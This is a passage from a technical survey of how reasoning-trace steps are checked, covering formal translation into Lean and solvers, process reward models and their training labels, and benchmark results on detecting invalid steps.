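Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows. The paper adds that if the trace had said "at most 15", the solver would have reported a contradiction. But the printed formulas don't contradict that claim, because a boy of 14 is both at most 15 and at most 18, and the right verdict would be "ungrounded". This minor slip shows how easily a reader takes a formula to mean what the sentence suggests.

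For mathematics, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, use Lean 4, a language for writing theorems and proofs that a program can check. GPT-4o writes a theorem that would justify the step. If the step rearranges an inequality, for instance, the old inequality becomes the assumption and the new one the goal. A second model tries to prove the theorem, and Lean checks the proof. There are four possible outcomes:

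1. The step needs no check, for example because it only repeats something.
2. The translation fails.
3. The theorem has a proof that Lean accepts.
4. The theorem is well formed, but the prover finds no proof.

The fourth outcome can occur even when the step is correct, because GPT-4o may have written an unprovable theorem for it or the prover may have run out of attempts. Because of this noise, Safe uses a small neural network to turn the sequence of outcomes into one score for the whole solution. It then combines that score with one from a process reward model. The final score is therefore a learned estimate, even though Lean checks each proof exactly.

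### One trace, two checks

The broken deduction about Fae the cat shows how an entailment check and a formal check can disagree. The context is:

- cat(Fae)
- for all x, cat(x) → carnivore(x)
- for all x, carnivore(x) → mammal(x)
- for all x, vertebrate(x) → animal(x)

The table shows invented but plausible scores for ReCEval's entailment test, alongside a solver's check of whether each conclusion follows from the context and the earlier conclusions.

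| Step | Entailment within the step | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a cat, and cats are carnivores. So Fae is a carnivore. | 0.98 | Follows |
| Fae is a carnivore, and carnivores are mammals. So Fae is a mammal. | 0.98 | Follows |
| Fae is a mammal, and mammals are vertebrates. So Fae is a vertebrate. | 0.97 | Does not follow |
| Fae is a vertebrate, and vertebrates are animals. So Fae is an animal. | 0.98 | Follows |

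The lowest entailment score is 0.97 and no two statements conflict, so the trace passes the entailment check. The solver rejects the third step because it finds a situation in which the context and the first two conclusions are true but Fae is not a vertebrate. This is possible because nothing in the context connects mammals with vertebrates. The classifier can't detect the gap because the third step states the missing premise itself, and the entailment test covers only claims inside the step.

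*VeriCoT* would probably pass the trace, listing "mammals are vertebrates" as a common-sense premise. That verdict is right only if the task allows outside knowledge.

The opposite disagreement is more likely in arithmetic. A solver can check 25 + 144 = 169 by calculation, whereas an entailment classifier can rely only on what it learned from sentences. When Golovneva and colleagues deliberately damaged correct traces, the best correlation between their contradiction-based scores and the damage was 0.92 for science deductions but 0.33 for competition mathematics.

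### When the formula doesn't match the sentence

A solver verifies a formula, which may not mean the same thing as the sentence it was translated from. *VeriCoT* acknowledges this problem. Its method can prove that the translated trace follows from the translated premises, but it can't guarantee that the original text is correct.

In Charlie's case, for example, the last step of the trace is "Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023," and the paper translates it as Qualifies(charlie), which omits the year. This is harmless here because the rest of the argument is about 2023. But if the trace had concluded that Charlie qualifies in 2030, when he will be at least 24, omitting the year would produce the same formula, and the solver would accept a false conclusion.

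Translation can also make a good step fail. In the triangle problem, "c² = 169, so c = 13" is fine, because c is a length. A literal translation into Lean would be:

`theorem step5 (c : ℝ) (h : c ^ 2 = 169) : c = 13`

This theorem is false, because c could be −13. The translator has to add the assumption 0 < c, which is only implicit in the sentence. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) lists such implicit constraints, along with variable types, among the things a translation into Lean has to get right. Types can also cause false passes. If a translator declares the numbers to be natural numbers, Lean will prove that 5 − 12 = 0, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero.

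It is hard to say how often translation goes wrong because the figures for both systems also include failures with other causes. The table shows the results for *VeriCoT* with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model.

| Dataset | Correct final answers | Traces that pass | Traces that pass without added premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 2.9% |
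| SARA (tax law) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 0.6% |

Most traces fail, including most of those with correct answers in biomedicine and tax law. Ungrounded steps are the most common reason. When the model revised its traces in response to the checker's feedback, contradictions and ungrounded steps became less frequent, but the rate of translation failures hardly changed. This may be because translation failures come from the translator or the limits of the formal language, which better reasoning doesn't fix.

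In Safe, the prover can prove more than 80% of the theorems within a limited number of attempts. The rest either come from wrong steps or wrong translations, or are true theorems that the prover failed to prove. Liu and colleagues also note that Lean may struggle to express geometry and combinatorics, so some sound steps never become theorems.

These numbers cover only the failures that the systems can detect. When a translation is well formed but differs in meaning from the original sentence, as with the missing year, the checker records an ordinary pass or failure. To find such cases, someone has to compare the formula with the sentence, which takes the kind of judgment the solver was meant to replace. The added premises need the same scrutiny. A separate judge model found between 84% and 93% of *VeriCoT*'s common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, so a trace can pass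 even when it relies on a premise that a reader would reject.

Long traces make the problem worse. If a translator gets each step right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 13% chance of translating a 100-step trace without a mistake.

### Proofs written in a formal language

The steps need no translation if the model writes its proof directly in Lean. A proof in Lean transforms a precise list of assumptions and goals, one command at a time, until no goals remain. The checker applies the same fixed rules to every command, which makes it stricter than a mathematician reading prose. *Expected Value Alignment* points out that a true statement can still be unusable at a given point, for example because it mentions objects that the proof hasn't introduced. A terse command can be valid without any explanation.

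Until recently, models could seldom write such proofs for hard problems. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-Prover, with a budget of 16 × 6,400 samples, proved 60.2% of the problems in miniF2F, which ranges from school to undergraduate mathematics. On FIMO, a set at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, it proved 3.4%. By 2026, however, AI agents were writing very long formal proofs that a proof checker accepts.

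The checker can determine whether these proofs are valid without anyone reading them or knowing how the agents found them. The agents may have planned the argument, adapted a proof from their training data, or tried thousands of variations until one worked, and the result would be the same. People still need to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and any axioms the agents added, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement also passes. The translation gap remains, but only in those parts, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

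The proof checker's verdict applies only to the formal proof, not to the pages of ordinary prose an agent may also write while it works. That prose can contain false starts and invalid steps, so an invalid reasoning trace can still lead to a valid proof.

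## What does a process reward model score?

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model further trained to score each step of a reasoning trace, usually from 0 to 1. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, to steer a search through partial solutions, or as a reward in training. Depending on the PRM, the score rates either whether the step is correct or how often a model would reach the right answer from that point. A step can score high on one of these measures and low on the other.

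### From text to a number

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, describe a common design. The PRM receives the problem x and the steps s₁ to s_T, with a special marker after each step:

x, s₁, marker, s₂, marker, …, s_T, marker

At each marker, the PRM computes a raw score for every token that could come next. Only the raw scores for "Yes" and "No" matter here. If these are a and b, the step's score is

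eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

With a = 2.2 and b = 0, for example, the step scores 0.90. The model processes text from left to right, so the score at the third marker depends only on the problem and the first three steps. A PRM can therefore score an unfinished solution. It can also score every step of a finished one in a single pass, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* does (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023).

Other PRMs replace the "Yes" and "No" tokens with a small added network that converts the model's internal state at each marker into a score. In either design, the developers usually train the PRM on labelled steps by minimising

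−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)],

where y is the label and r is the PRM's score. If the label is 1, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training therefore moves the scores towards whatever the labels record, and nothing in the design ties them to validity.

To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores into one number. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. The minimum is 0.4 and the product is about 0.29. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the minimum. Lightman and colleagues use the product, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. They note that the product slightly favours short solutions. Five steps that score 0.95 each give 0.77, but twenty give 0.36. The choice made little difference in their test, where the PRM picked one of 1,860 solutions to each problem. Its picks had the right answer 78.2%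 of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, paid people to label steps that a model had written for problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. These are *correctness labels*, which record whether a step is free of error, but the instructions were more specific than that:

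- A step is *neutral* if it is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computations in it are easy to verify.
- It is *positive* if it meets those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- It is *negative* otherwise.

In the triangle problem, "The larger acute angle is about 67°" would be neutral, because it is true but doesn't help find the perimeter. A "positive" step must therefore be both valid and useful. Lightman and colleagues mostly remove the usefulness requirement by counting neutral steps as positive when they compute scores. The standard is still slightly stricter than validity, because a correct step whose computation is hard to check counts as negative.

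The labellers usually stopped at the first negative step. They knew the right final answer but did not see a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave them solutions that had a wrong answer and a high score from the best PRM at the time, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

Some human labels also depend on where a step leads. *AutoPRM* (2024) asks annotators to find the first "significant error", as defined in a 2022 paper by Uesato and colleagues. A step contains a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect, or if the correct solution can't be reached without revising the step. The second condition concerns the rest of the solution, not whether the step follows from earlier ones.

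### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues found a way to do without them. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate it, a model called the completer starts from the step and writes N different continuations, and a program checks how many reach the known right answer. If K of them do, there are two possible labels:

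- The *soft* label is K/N.
- The *hard* label is 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

These are *value labels*, and estimating them from random samples is called Monte Carlo estimation. Wang and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

Value labels can be high for an invalid step and low for a valid one. Suppose a trace for the triangle problem says "c² = 169, so c = 14." Six of the eight continuations correct c to 13, since 14² is 196, and answer 30. The other two keep c = 14 and answer 31. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1, although the step is invalid. If the first step of an olympiad solution is a valid deduction, but the problem is too hard for the completer and all eight continuations fail, both labels are 0.

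*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* argues that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it. The paper compares hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K. Each completer's labels matched the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. The figure was 63% for the largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, and 66% for one with 1.5 billion. Larger models probably did no better because a strong completer solves more of the hard problems but also repairs more of the bad steps.

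The paper partly addresses this by having a judge model read each successful continuation and discount it if it explicitly corrects the step. With the best combination of completer and judge, agreement rose to 71%. This method deals only with invalid steps that pass. It doesn't help when every continuation from a valid step fails, because those continuations contain no evidence that the step was sound.

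Wang and colleagues had reported a much better figure. They labelled 160 steps from primary-school problems by hand and found that hard labels from four continuations were 86% accurate. Much of the difference may be because their problems were easier and most of PRM800K consists of convincing wrong solutions.

They also found that accuracy fell when they sampled more than four continuations. An invalid step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one continuation recovers from it. If each continuation has a 20% chance of recovering, the chance that the step gets this label is 59% with four continuations, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen.

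Soft labels do improve with more samples. If the true chance of success is 0.5, eight continuations will still produce six or more successes about 14% of the time. For this reason, the PRM that Li and colleagues train outputs two numbers for each step: an estimate μ of the chance of success, and a concentration κ that indicates how reliable the estimate is. The standard deviation is

√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)),

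so an estimate of 0.75 has a standard deviation of 0.15 if κ is 7, and 0.04 if κ is 99. This measures uncertainty about eventual success. A million continuations from "c = 14" might show that the chance of recovery is exactly 0.75, and the step would still be invalid.

Researchers still use value labels, including outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM for writing software tests. Its labels depend mostly on how the success rate after a step compares with the rate before it, so a step on a hard problem can pass even if success is unlikely throughout. People who inspected 450 of the labels kept 404 (90%), but correcting existing labels tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

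### Three quantities

PRM papers use the word "score" for at least three quantities. In the table, "given the text so far" means given the problem and the steps up to and including step t.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Step correctness | rₜ = probability that step t is correct, given the text so far |
| Eventual success | qₜ = probability that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far |
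| Position of the first error | probability that step j is the first error = r₁ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ) |

The probability that a step is correct and the probability of eventual success look alike, but they have different sources. A step is already correct or incorrect when the PRM reads it, so a perfect PRM would output only 0 or 1, and any value in between reflects the PRM's uncertainty. Eventual success depends on a continuation that doesn't exist yet, so even a perfect estimate can be 0.75, and it changes with the model that writes the continuation. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) reserves the name "PRM" for models that estimate correctness and calls those that estimate eventual success "value models". Most papers use "PRM" for both.

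The third formula, used in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), predicts where a solution first goes wrong from its step scores. With scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the probabilities that the first error is at steps 1 to 4 are 0.10, 0.09, 0.49 and 0.03, so the first error is most likely at step 3. The remaining 0.29, which is the product of the four scores, is the probability that there is no error. These probabilities are exact only if each score is the probability that a step is correct when all the earlier ones are. Labelling only up to the first error fits that requirement, because the PRM then never trains on steps that follow a mistake.

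Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, multiply step probabilities in the same way, but their PRM predicts when a trace first enters a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the right answer. They treat any trace with a correct final answer as never having entered one. A trace that contains the invalid step "c = 14" but still reaches the right answer would therefore count as free of wrong states.

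How to combine step scores also depends on what they estimate. Suppose a model solves a hard problem without a mistake, and its chance of success after each step is 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The product is about 0.14 and the minimum is 0.3, but both are low only because the chance of success was low early on. The right score for the solution is the last value, 1. Consistent with this, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that PRMs trained on value labels picked better solutions when they used the last score. PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge model did better with the product or minimum.

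The last step usually contains the final answer, so scoring a solution by its last step comes close to judging the answer alone. For four publicly released PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so taking the minimum over all steps gives the last step's score in those cases too.

### A comparison by the Qwen team

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who develop Alibaba's Qwen models, trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on different labels and gave each version two tests. On *ProcessBench*, it had to find the first error in a solution or report that there was none. Its F1 score on this test is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. In the other test, it picked one of eight solutions to each problem and was scored only on whether the final answer was correct.

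| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Picks with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model (same Qwen data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, and it used the smallest dataset. The order of the last three rows reverses when only the final answer counts, but those final-answer scores differ by about one percentage point. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better than any of these PRMs, at 66.2%.

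Comparing the second and third rows best isolates the effect of the labels, because those PRMs trained on the same solutions and only the labels differed. PRM800K also uses different problems, and its solutions come from a different model, so its advantage may not come entirely from its labels.

The errors on hard problems partly match what we would expect from value labels. The PRM in the second row accepted 91% of correct solutions to primary-school problems but only 54% of those to olympiad-level ones, as it should if valid steps on hard problems often receive a label of 0. But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite problem, accepting 95% of the correct olympiad-level solutions and locating the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones.

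The team's remedy, *consensus filtering*, keeps a solution only if the labels from the continuations and the judge model agree on where the first error is. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. The team also filtered a larger PRM dataset from 3 million examples to 1.5 million. Hard labels worked much better than soft ones after this filtering, though there had been little difference before.

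Consensus filtering avoids conflicts between the two kinds of label without deciding which is right. If the continuations recover from "c = 14" but the judge rejects it, the filter removes the solution from the training data. It also removes a solution if the judge accepts a valid step but every continuation from that step fails. The PRM is therefore trained on fewer cases in which a step's validity doesn't match the eventual outcome. Even so, the team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM found 54% of the errors in solutions with correct answers, compared with 38% for the one trained on human labels.

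### Writing a critique before scoring

The PRMs described so far output a score directly. A *generative* PRM first writes a critique, which lets it use more computation on a difficult step. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) applies this idea to whole solutions, averaging the scores from several critiques of the same solution. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies it to each step. Its PRM writes a critique of a step, then writes "correct" or "incorrect", and moves on to the next. The probability it assigns to the word "correct" can serve as the step's score.

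To train their process reward model (PRM), Khalifa and colleagues had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, critique solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. These contained about 8,000 step labels, yet the resulting PRM outperformed a conventional one trained from the same base model on 712,000.

The selection compares only the critiques' verdicts with the human labels, so a critique with a bad argument can pass if it reaches the right verdict. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some such critiques may remain in the data. A critique is also a reasoning trace, so one can ask whether it is valid and faithful, and whether the score depends on it.

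Writing a critique doesn't always help. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained one PRM to write only verdicts and another to explain each verdict before giving it. The verdict-only PRM scored 67.5 on *ProcessBench*, and the one that wrote explanations scored 65.7. Their results may differ from those of Khalifa and colleagues because they started from an ordinary chat model, while Khalifa and colleagues started from models that already produced long reasoning.

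### Training without step labels

Rahman and colleagues used a judge model to label the steps, without human labels or known answers. The judge checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. Their labels matched the majority verdict on 89% of those steps and the verdict from a single check on 76%.

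A PRM trained on these majority verdicts did slightly better than one trained on labels from a judge that was given the right answer (67.5 against 66.4). Rahman and colleagues explain that having the answer biased the judge, which accepted flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in those that didn't. Majority voting removes only mistakes that vary between checks, so if the judge always misses a certain kind of error, all 16 checks will miss it.

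Gadetsky and colleagues use a language model's token probabilities instead of its written verdicts. To test whether step 3 contains the first error, they put a plus sign after steps 1 and 2 and a minus sign after step 3. They then add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the language model gives to those signs:

log p₁⁺ + log p₂⁺ + log p₃⁻.

A high total means that this marking is plausible according to the language model. The method scores several solutions together in one long text, so that the marked solutions at the start serve as examples for the later ones. The PRM then learns to predict error positions that have high totals. The total could be misleadingly high when every solution had its error marked at the same position, so the method corrects for this. It found first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when it scored each solution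 separately. But because the PRM learns from the language model's scores, it may also miss errors that the language model misses.

Jia and colleagues use the correctness of the final answer, but no continuations or step labels. Their PRM estimates for each point in the trace the probability pₜ that an error has already occurred. It combines these into one estimate for the whole trace,

p = Σ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ proportional to e^(pₜ/α),

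and training compares this estimate with whether the final answer is wrong. The weights favour the points where an error seems most likely. If the four estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and α is 0.2, then p is 0.89, while the plain average would be 0.5. When Jia and colleagues simply took the maximum instead, the PRM learned to judge only the complete solution and gave no useful scores before the end.

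They prove that, under certain assumptions and with a small enough α, the loss is lowest when the PRM identifies errors correctly. The proof requires each trace to be labeled by whether it contains an error, but in their experiments they label traces only by whether the final answer is wrong. A trace that reaches 30 cm despite an invalid step therefore counts as error-free, so the proof doesn't cover it.

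Labels from proof checkers are closer to validity if the formal version of each step matches the prose. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels for proofs in ordinary language on Lean, and lists FoVer as an earlier method that takes its labels from Z3 and the proof checker Isabelle.

### What goes in

All the PRMs described here take the problem and the text of the solution as input. Several compute scores from their own internal activations, but none takes as input the activations of the model that wrote the trace. A PRM will therefore give the triangle trace the same scores whether the model calculated the 13 or recalled it, apart from any randomness in a written critique. Value labels can depend on the model that wrote the trace, if it also writes the continuations, but they measure what it can do after a step, not how it produced the step.

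## How well do step checkers find invalid steps?

Researchers test a checker on solutions whose errors someone has already found. In the most common design, experts mark the first wrong step in each solution, if there is one. The checker must then find that step in the same solution or report that there is none.

### Two kinds of test

*ProcessBench* follows this design with 3,400 solutions, which twelve open Qwen and Llama models generated in 2024. The problems come from GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

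One problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The first two steps of the solution correctly reduce 568° to 208°. The third step gives the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because cos 30° is positive and cos 150° is negative. A checker gets this item right only if it identifies the third step.

For *ProcessBench*, three people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise labelled each solution, with a reference solution available. If they disagreed, up to two more people labelled it. *ProcessBench* includes only solutions with three matching labels, a rule that excluded about 30% of them. Many of the excluded solutions were probably hard to judge, so checkers may score better on *ProcessBench* than they would on unselected solutions.

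The F1 score used for *ProcessBench* is low for a checker that does well only on correct solutions or only on flawed ones. A checker that always reports "no error" is 100% accurate on correct solutions and 0% accurate on flawed ones. The plain average of those two accuracies is 50%, but the checker's F1 is 0.

PRMBench, from 2025, requires a checker to judge every step. According to Pandit and colleagues, its developers had a language model insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset. This let them choose the kind of error, and they defined nine kinds in three groups: simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. But inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. The simplicity group includes redundant steps, which may be valid, so the overall score doesn't measure validity alone.

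Another problem is that many PRMs are trained on PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes these models from its PRMBench comparison for this reason, but other papers include them.

### Invalid steps behind correct answers

*ProcessBench* started with equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Experts then found errors in many of the solutions with right answers.

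| Problems | Solutions with the right answer | Of these, solutions with an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

Errors here include missing justifications as well as false statements. The models are two years old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The rise with difficulty is probably more durable, since it appeared for every model that wrote solutions.

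Developers often filter traces by their final answers to select training examples or assign rewards. If they had filtered these Omni-MATH solutions, about half of what they kept would have contained an invalid step. The experts found an error in more than 99% of the solutions with wrong answers, so a wrong answer is much better evidence of invalid reasoning than a right answer is of valid reasoning. Filtering by answer therefore removes a lot of bad reasoning but still leaves traces with invalid steps, and it works worst on the hardest problems. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer also reinforces any invalid steps that led to a correct one.

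### Harder solutions

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify because existing tests had become too easy. They took 80 problems from olympiad-level competitions held since 2024 and collected solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the samples (78.5%) involve open-ended problems, where a checker can't just compare the final answer with one it remembers. The table shows how well four checkers found the first error on each test.

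| Checker | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

The weaker language models failed by accepting almost everything. Llama's score of 2.5 means it passed nearly all the correct solutions and located almost none of the errors. Checkers that were better at solving hard problems tended to rank higher, which may mean that a checker needs some of that ability.

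GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 checkers, at 69.7. It reached 75.7 when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected as its answer. On the first-error task, a random guesser would score much lower than the 50 that Pandit and colleagues assume, because it would have to pick the right step as well as guess that there is an error.

Longer reasoning also helped. gpt-oss-120B's score for labelling individual steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over several short checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made little difference.

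### Scores from 2026

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75.8 on *ProcessBench* for a 14-billion-parameter PRM. This is the best PRM score in its table, but the table omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3. The table also lists 87.9 for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, so a general model is still well ahead of these specialised checkers.

The paper's process reward model (PRM) scored 74.6 on PRMBench, the highest score in the comparison. Its training included difficult examples from PRM800K, the dataset that PRMBench's solutions come from. Those examples probably explain little of the result, because a smaller version already scored 72.9 before training on them.

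Unlike most PRMs, GPRM reads the steps after the one it is judging. Access to later steps reduced how often it misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7% of cases, mainly because it stopped penalising detours that later steps justified. This is an advantage only if such detours are labelled as correct.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, test checkers on research mathematics. In their method, a language model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each module. In one olympiad solution, an early result is that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later step uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign, but S could contain 1 and −2. The mismatch is easier to see when the earlier result appears next to the step that uses it.

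One of their tests uses 16 proofs that AI systems wrote for research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5, a strong 2026 model, found 54% of the errors when it read each proof whole and 66% with the modules. About three-quarters of its objections were right in both cases. The improvement is only about three errors, so it is weak evidence for the method. With or without the modules, the model missed at least a third of the errors.

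Another test uses 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected a mistake. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the known errors, even with eight runs per paper. On Hard2Verify, eight runs of the same model caught around 90% of the wrong steps, but combining objections from several runs also adds false alarms.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) limits those false alarms to 5% of valid proofs and measures how many invalid proofs a checker can still reject. One version of its method rejected 82.9% of the invalid proofs in the Putnam100 set, but only 60.0% of those in a research-level set.

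Two smaller results suggest the difficulty isn't limited to these tests. *SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate 30 proofs from withdrawn machine-learning papers. The model rated a flawed proof worse than a sound one with probability 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers AI agents that use tools, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. An early mistake often makes later steps wrong too, and noticing those later errors is easier than finding the first one.

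### Does skill at one criterion carry over to another?

A checker that judges one of the four criteria (groundedness, validity, coherence and utility) well may judge another poorly. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores to see which of these skills tend to occur together.

- **Groundedness and validity** go together only weakly. In the REVEAL test, the classifier that was best at checking facts against Wikipedia was the worst at checking inferences.
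- **Validity and coherence** go together strongly. On PRMBench, checkers that were good at spotting contradictions between steps were usually good at spotting missing prerequisites.
- **Validity and utility** partly go together. Across PRMs, the score for finding errors in *ProcessBench* and the score for picking solutions with correct answers had an R² of 0.69. Differences in one score therefore account for 69% of the variation in the other, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83.

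Even the strong relationship has exceptions. In the PRMBench results that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues list, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 71.6 on contradictions but 47.4 on missing prerequisites.

These comparisons also can't show that learning one skill improves another, because a more capable model may be better at both. The Qwen team's comparison of training labels is more informative because every PRM in it started from the same model. The PRMs trained on value labels were worse than the others at finding errors but about as good at picking right answers. An overseer therefore can't infer from a PRM's success at picking answers that it detects invalid steps.

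### Too much credit for plausible steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted about 95% of the correct steps in PRMBench but also 69.3% of the wrong ones. They call this *overcredit bias* and attribute it partly to training data. In the PRM800K dataset, 73.1% of the steps are correct although only 14.2% of the solutions are, since a solution with one bad step usually has many good ones. A PRM trained on such data can do well by rating most steps as correct.

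Their alternative, PRISM, trains on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same beginning. It minimises

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the right and the wrong step, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right step's score rises above the wrong one's. PRISM accepted 47.1% of the wrong steps, a large improvement that still leaves almost half of them undetected. It also rejected more correct steps, 12.7% instead of 4.3%.

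Most of PRISM's training pairs use a later step from the same solution as the wrong next step. In the triangle problem, "the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13" could be placed right after the first step. That step is premature, but the 13 follows from the question. PRISM therefore learns to reject some valid steps because they come too early, which blurs validity and coherence.

Agrawal and colleagues say that existing PRMs consistently accept too many steps, but GenPRM-7B is an exception in their own table. It rejected 74% of the wrong steps and accepted only 52% of the correct ones. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, PRMs missed more errors, while general language models more often flagged steps before the real error.

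Errors can be harder to find in proofs that look rigorous. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a checker on 21 research proofs. Some of the flawed proofs were well organised but included false mathematical claims that were unfamiliar to the language model.

A step checker can still miss an invalid step when it writes out a critique. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where Qwen3-8B explained its checks and still got them wrong. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the result should be x + 59. Qwen3-8B restated the calculation in its critique without redoing it and accepted the step.

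Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model was already inclined towards a verdict before it wrote each paragraph of its critique. They tested this by changing its internal activations at the preceding paragraph break, and found that one change made it stricter and another made it more lenient. Applying the stricter setting to every solution caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. A checker's verdict can therefore depend partly on a general tendency to accept or reject, and not only on the step itself.

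### Validity and believability

Language models can also confuse whether a conclusion follows from its premises with whether it is true. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested this with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats" is valid if canines exist, but its conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines" is invalid, even though its conclusion is true.

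The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at judging validity.

| Argument | Answering directly | Writing out reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias as the average of two differences. For valid arguments, they subtract accuracy on false conclusions from accuracy on true ones. For invalid arguments, they subtract accuracy on true conclusions from accuracy on false ones. A result of 0 means that believability has no effect on average, and 1 means that it determines every verdict. When the models reasoned first instead of answering directly, the bias fell from 0.348 to 0.096 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B.

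A likely cause is that, inside the models, the pattern of activations that separates "valid" from "invalid" verdicts resembles the one that separates "true" from "false". Adding the "true" pattern to the activations could make a model call an invalid argument valid.

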